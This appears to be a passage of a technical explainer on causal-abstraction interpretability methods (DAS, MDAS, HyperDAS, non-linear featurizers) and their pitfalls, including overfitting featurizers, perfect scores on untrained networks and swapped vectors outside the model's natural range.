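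On *RAVEL* with Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7% when Sun and colleagues trained a separate HyperDAS for each of the five entity types, and 80.7% when they trained a single one for all five. MDAS scored 76.0%.

A network with this much freedom can also score well without finding any attribute. Suppose the target is the continent and the source is Tokyo. If the second network has access to the question in the base prompt, it can simply copy everything when the question is about the continent and nothing otherwise.

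| Base prompt | What the rule does | Model's answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Copies the full vector | Asia | Asia |
| "Paris is in the country of" | Nothing | France | France |
| "People in Paris speak" | Nothing | French | French |

A search method could swap the full vector when the question asks about the targeted attribute, such as continent, and leave the vector unchanged when the question asks about another, such as language. If full-vector swaps always worked, every answer would be correct and both Cause and Isolation would be perfect. Yet no attribute would have been separated from any other, because this rule never has to change the continent and preserve the language in the same vector. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS learned the second half of the rule in training, and stopped intervening when the question was not about the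 targeted attribute.

An isolation test can't detect this rule, because the rule passes such tests. Randomising the pairs doesn't help, because the rule works whatever attributes the two cities have, and it would work equally well for cities outside the training data.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt from the first mention of the attribute onwards, so the second network cannot take those tokens as input or select them as the place for a swap. It then has to select a token and a subspace for "Paris" without information about whether the question is about the continent or the language. The mask has to cover every clue, including the solved examples at the start of some *RAVEL* prompts, which reveal the question before the city's name appears.

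One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the mask works. Sun and colleagues trained a version for cities that copies whole vectors instead of subspaces. If information about what the prompt asked still reached this version, it could follow the rule and score far above 50%. It scored 49.1%, with 0.8% for Cause and 97.4% for Isolation, so it had learned to change almost nothing.

### Reading from one token and writing to another

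Even with the mask, HyperDAS treats the two prompts differently. For three-token city names, it nearly always copies from the last token of the source city but prefers to write to the second-to-last token of the base city. If the country were stored at one of these tokens, one would expect HyperDAS to read and change it at the same token.

Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a symmetric variant, which has to treat the two prompts alike and settles on the last token in both. Its average was 76.9%, less than a point above MDAS. The Disentangle scores for each type of entity, calculated from the published Cause and Isolation scores, show where the loss comes from:

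| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |

Most of the drop comes from verbs. On the other four types, the symmetric variant averages 80.5%, close to the ordinary version's 81.8% and well above MDAS's 75.6%. On cities, it does slightly better than the ordinary version. The advantage therefore depends on reading and writing in different places for verbs but not for cities. A symmetric variant trained on all five types at once scored only 54.8%, little better than making no swap, so the symmetric version may also be harder to train.

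Some of HyperDAS's other choices are hard to interpret. At layer 29, it often writes to punctuation in prompts formatted as data files, although punctuation was not previously known to store attributes there. During training, Sun and colleagues penalise HyperDAS for copying one source token into several base tokens. When they made this penalty too strong, HyperDAS instead blended many source vectors into one. It still reached a Disentangle score of about 94% for occupations, but it failed once it had to pair single tokens. Sun and colleagues consider such blending closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

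A test on new entities would be a useful further control. Sun and colleagues tested on new prompts but mostly reused the entities from training, including all 928 laureates. A network that reads both prompts has more opportunity than plain DAS to learn something specific to each name, and their test can't detect whether it has.

### A theorem about unrestricted featurizers

DAS, MDAS and HyperDAS all swap along straight directions. A more general featurizer can use any reversible map, including a nonlinear one. It maps the hidden vector to new coordinates, replaces some of them with the source's, and maps the result back.

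Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no further restriction, this test is empty. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some featurizer makes every swap give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different hidden vectors at every layer.
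- At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each input has its own hidden vector, a sufficiently complex featurizer can identify the input from that vector, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and put each one in separate coordinates. After the swap, its reverse map can map the result to a hidden vector that produces the required answer. The featurizer then contains the algorithm, and the network only turns the vector into an output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

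The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for an untrained transformer, the usual design of a language model, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle when a model has many more possible outputs than dimensions, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect score on an isolation test at a single token. Its third assumption provides a hidden vector for each answer separately, but *RAVEL* requires one vector that works for several questions. When Tokyo's continent is swapped into Paris, the same vector must lead to "Asia" when the question is about the continent, and still lead to "France" and "French" when it is about the country or language. If the question comes after the city's name, a featurizer that works only on the name's last token can't choose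 a different vector for each question. A featurizer that covers the question too could use the same trick as the unmasked HyperDAS. Isolation tests therefore constrain a flexible featurizer if the swap takes place before the question.

Randomised pairs stop a method from confusing two variables, but they are less useful when a featurizer calculates the right variable by itself, because it isn't confusing the two.

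### Perfect scores on untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show that training can find such a featurizer. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds: whole neurons, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks of different sizes. They first returned to the equality task, in which a network receives four objects and must compare two pairs.

With rotations, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in its first. With a large reversible network, the difference disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The same method reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50%. A researcher using only the reversible network could not have told where the trained network keeps its variables, and might have found them in an untrained network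 too.

The flexible featurizer did not succeed with every algorithm. When the algorithm's variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of featurizer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small. The theorem covers featurizers of any complexity, but practical ones have limited complexity.

The next experiment used sentences about two people, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable for the order of the names, and uses it to pick the person whose name hasn't been repeated. The models came from the Pythia series and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task.

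With a reversible network as the featurizer, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, since they can't solve the task, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem requires. The results for the largest model depended on the featurizer's complexity:

| Featurizer | Result during training of the 410-million-parameter model |
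|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect IIA from the start |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect IIA only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The model itself began to solve the task at about step 3,000. The score with rotations followed the model's progress most closely, so it seems to reflect what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

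If the model encodes a variable non-linearly, a rotation may miss it, but a featurizer flexible enough to find it may also find variables the model doesn't encode. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two risks. Researchers studying probes faced the same problem and never resolved it.

Two controls make the dilemma less severe. One is to run the same search on an untrained network and report both scores. A featurizer that reaches 100% on random weights provides no evidence about a trained model, while a large gap between the two scores shows that training mattered. For cities, the answers to preserve would have to come from the dataset, because an untrained model hasn't learned that Paris is in France.

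The other control is to test on new entities. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible featurizer had low IIA on the test set, so it had evidently learned rules for particular names. But the MDAS subspace for continents in Llama2-7B usually worked on cities outside its training data, which it could not have done by memorising the training cities.

### Non-linear search in the 2025 shared task

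The dilemma soon affected a public competition. In the BlackboxNLP shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS. One of them passes the hidden vector through a small MLP and then a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. It does this only during training. The other leaves out the MLP and keeps the tanh. Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, give these results for Llama-3.1 8B. The figures are IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

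| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | No entry |

The score for country at its best layer rose the most, from 64 to 79. Ordinary DAS may have missed part of how Llama stores the country, or the new methods may have learned to supply it themselves. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem and ask for more controls to check that the variable is in the model.

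The carry variable provides a partial check. Llama showed only faint signs of having one, so a method that could create any variable should have raised the carry score the most. The version with tanh didn't raise it at all, which suggests that this version has limited power to create variables and makes it more likely that the gains for cities reflect the model. But this is a single comparison on a different task, and the more flexible version has no score for the carry.

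The isolation prompts in *MIB* penalise a method that replaces the whole city, but neither they nor the random choice of pairs can rule out a featurizer that has memorised which cities belong to which country. Scores on cities absent from training would test for this, as would running both methods on a version of Llama with random weights. Another option is a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for probes in 2019, in which the same method has to learn arbitrary labels. If a featurizer can learn to swap a made-up attribute assigned to cities at random, its success with the country is weaker evidence about the model.

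The simpler method did as well as the one with the MLP. Extra flexibility adds risk, so the more restricted featurizer is the better choice when the scores are equal.

### Vectors outside the model's normal range

Restricting a search to straight directions doesn't ensure that the model could have produced the swapped vector. Grant and colleagues proved for a disc that combining parts of two natural vectors can give a point outside the natural range. In November 2025 they also measured this effect in practice for three interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other.

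A swap can produce a hidden state that doesn't occur on ordinary inputs. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Some of these departures have no effect on later computation. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap that leaves it at 0.3 has the same effect as one that leaves it at 0.9, even if 0.3 never occurs with those values of the other coordinates. Such a departure doesn't undermine the claim that this coordinate controls the answer.

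Other departures activate units that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts vectors of four numbers into classes A and B. It has three hidden units and answers A if any of them is active. The third is

third unit = ReLU(first number + second number − third number − fourth number)

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third hidden unit is zero for all four inputs, and the network uses the other two hidden units to recognise class A.

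Suppose a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. The first two units are still inactive. Only the third unit, active for the first time with a value of 0.5, changed the answer. The experiment therefore confirms the researcher's hypothesis through a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. The inactive pathway in the network that copies a number is similar, because its second hidden number is always 0 on real inputs but 2 after the swap.

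A departure can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to the same network. After the intervention, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. On natural inputs, a value just above 0.75 never leads to C. A researcher who tested only low values would think the intervention had no side effects.

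For cities, isolation tests cover some of these contexts because they use several questions to test the same altered vector, but they would miss a change that appears only in an untested prompt. Randomised pairs can make the problem worse. They deliberately combine values that rarely occur together, which the model is least likely to have produced itself. Training data that prevents a method from mixing two attributes may therefore also push the swapped vectors further from the normal range.

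### Keeping swapped vectors close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they collect natural vectors that already have the values the swapped vector should have, and take their average as a target. The penalty is

penalty = ½ × squared distance to the target − ½ × cosine with the target

The penalty is small when the swapped vector is near the target and points the same way. Training minimises the DAS loss plus this penalty times a chosen weight. Adding the penalty with a small weight to Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters brought the swapped vectors closer to the natural ones and left IIA as high as before. Some of their earlier distance from the natural vectors was therefore not needed to produce the right answers.

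They also tested a modified penalty that applies only to the subspaces carrying the variables. The data were artificial vectors with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, divided into ten classes. The swapped vectors were at a distance of 0.032 from the natural distribution after training with the usual DAS loss, and 0.007 after training with the modified penalty alone. IIA was above 99% in both cases, so it did not show that one subspace produced much more natural vectors than the other.

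The difference did appear when Grant and colleagues trained on one group of classes and tested on another. The penalty improved results on the new classes, and runs with larger departures in training tended to have lower IIA there. Testing on new entities may therefore reveal harmful departures as well as memorisation, although this evidence comes from a very simple artificial task.

The penalty reduces all departures from natural vectors, including harmless ones, and doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are harmless. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmless departures from harmful ones. They recommend reporting how far swapped vectors depart from natural ones in ways that can affect later layers, and testing the same intervention in different contexts.

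Cities present a further difficulty because the target has to come from real examples. If a swap gives Paris the continent of Tokyo, the target would be the average vector of cities that are in both France and Asia, and there are none. The modified penalty could compare the continent subspace alone with that of real Asian cities, but this would not show whether the model can handle "Asia" and "France" together. A language swap from Toronto into Montréal is easier to check because the result should resemble an English-speaking city in Canada, and researchers can compare it with the vectors of several real ones.
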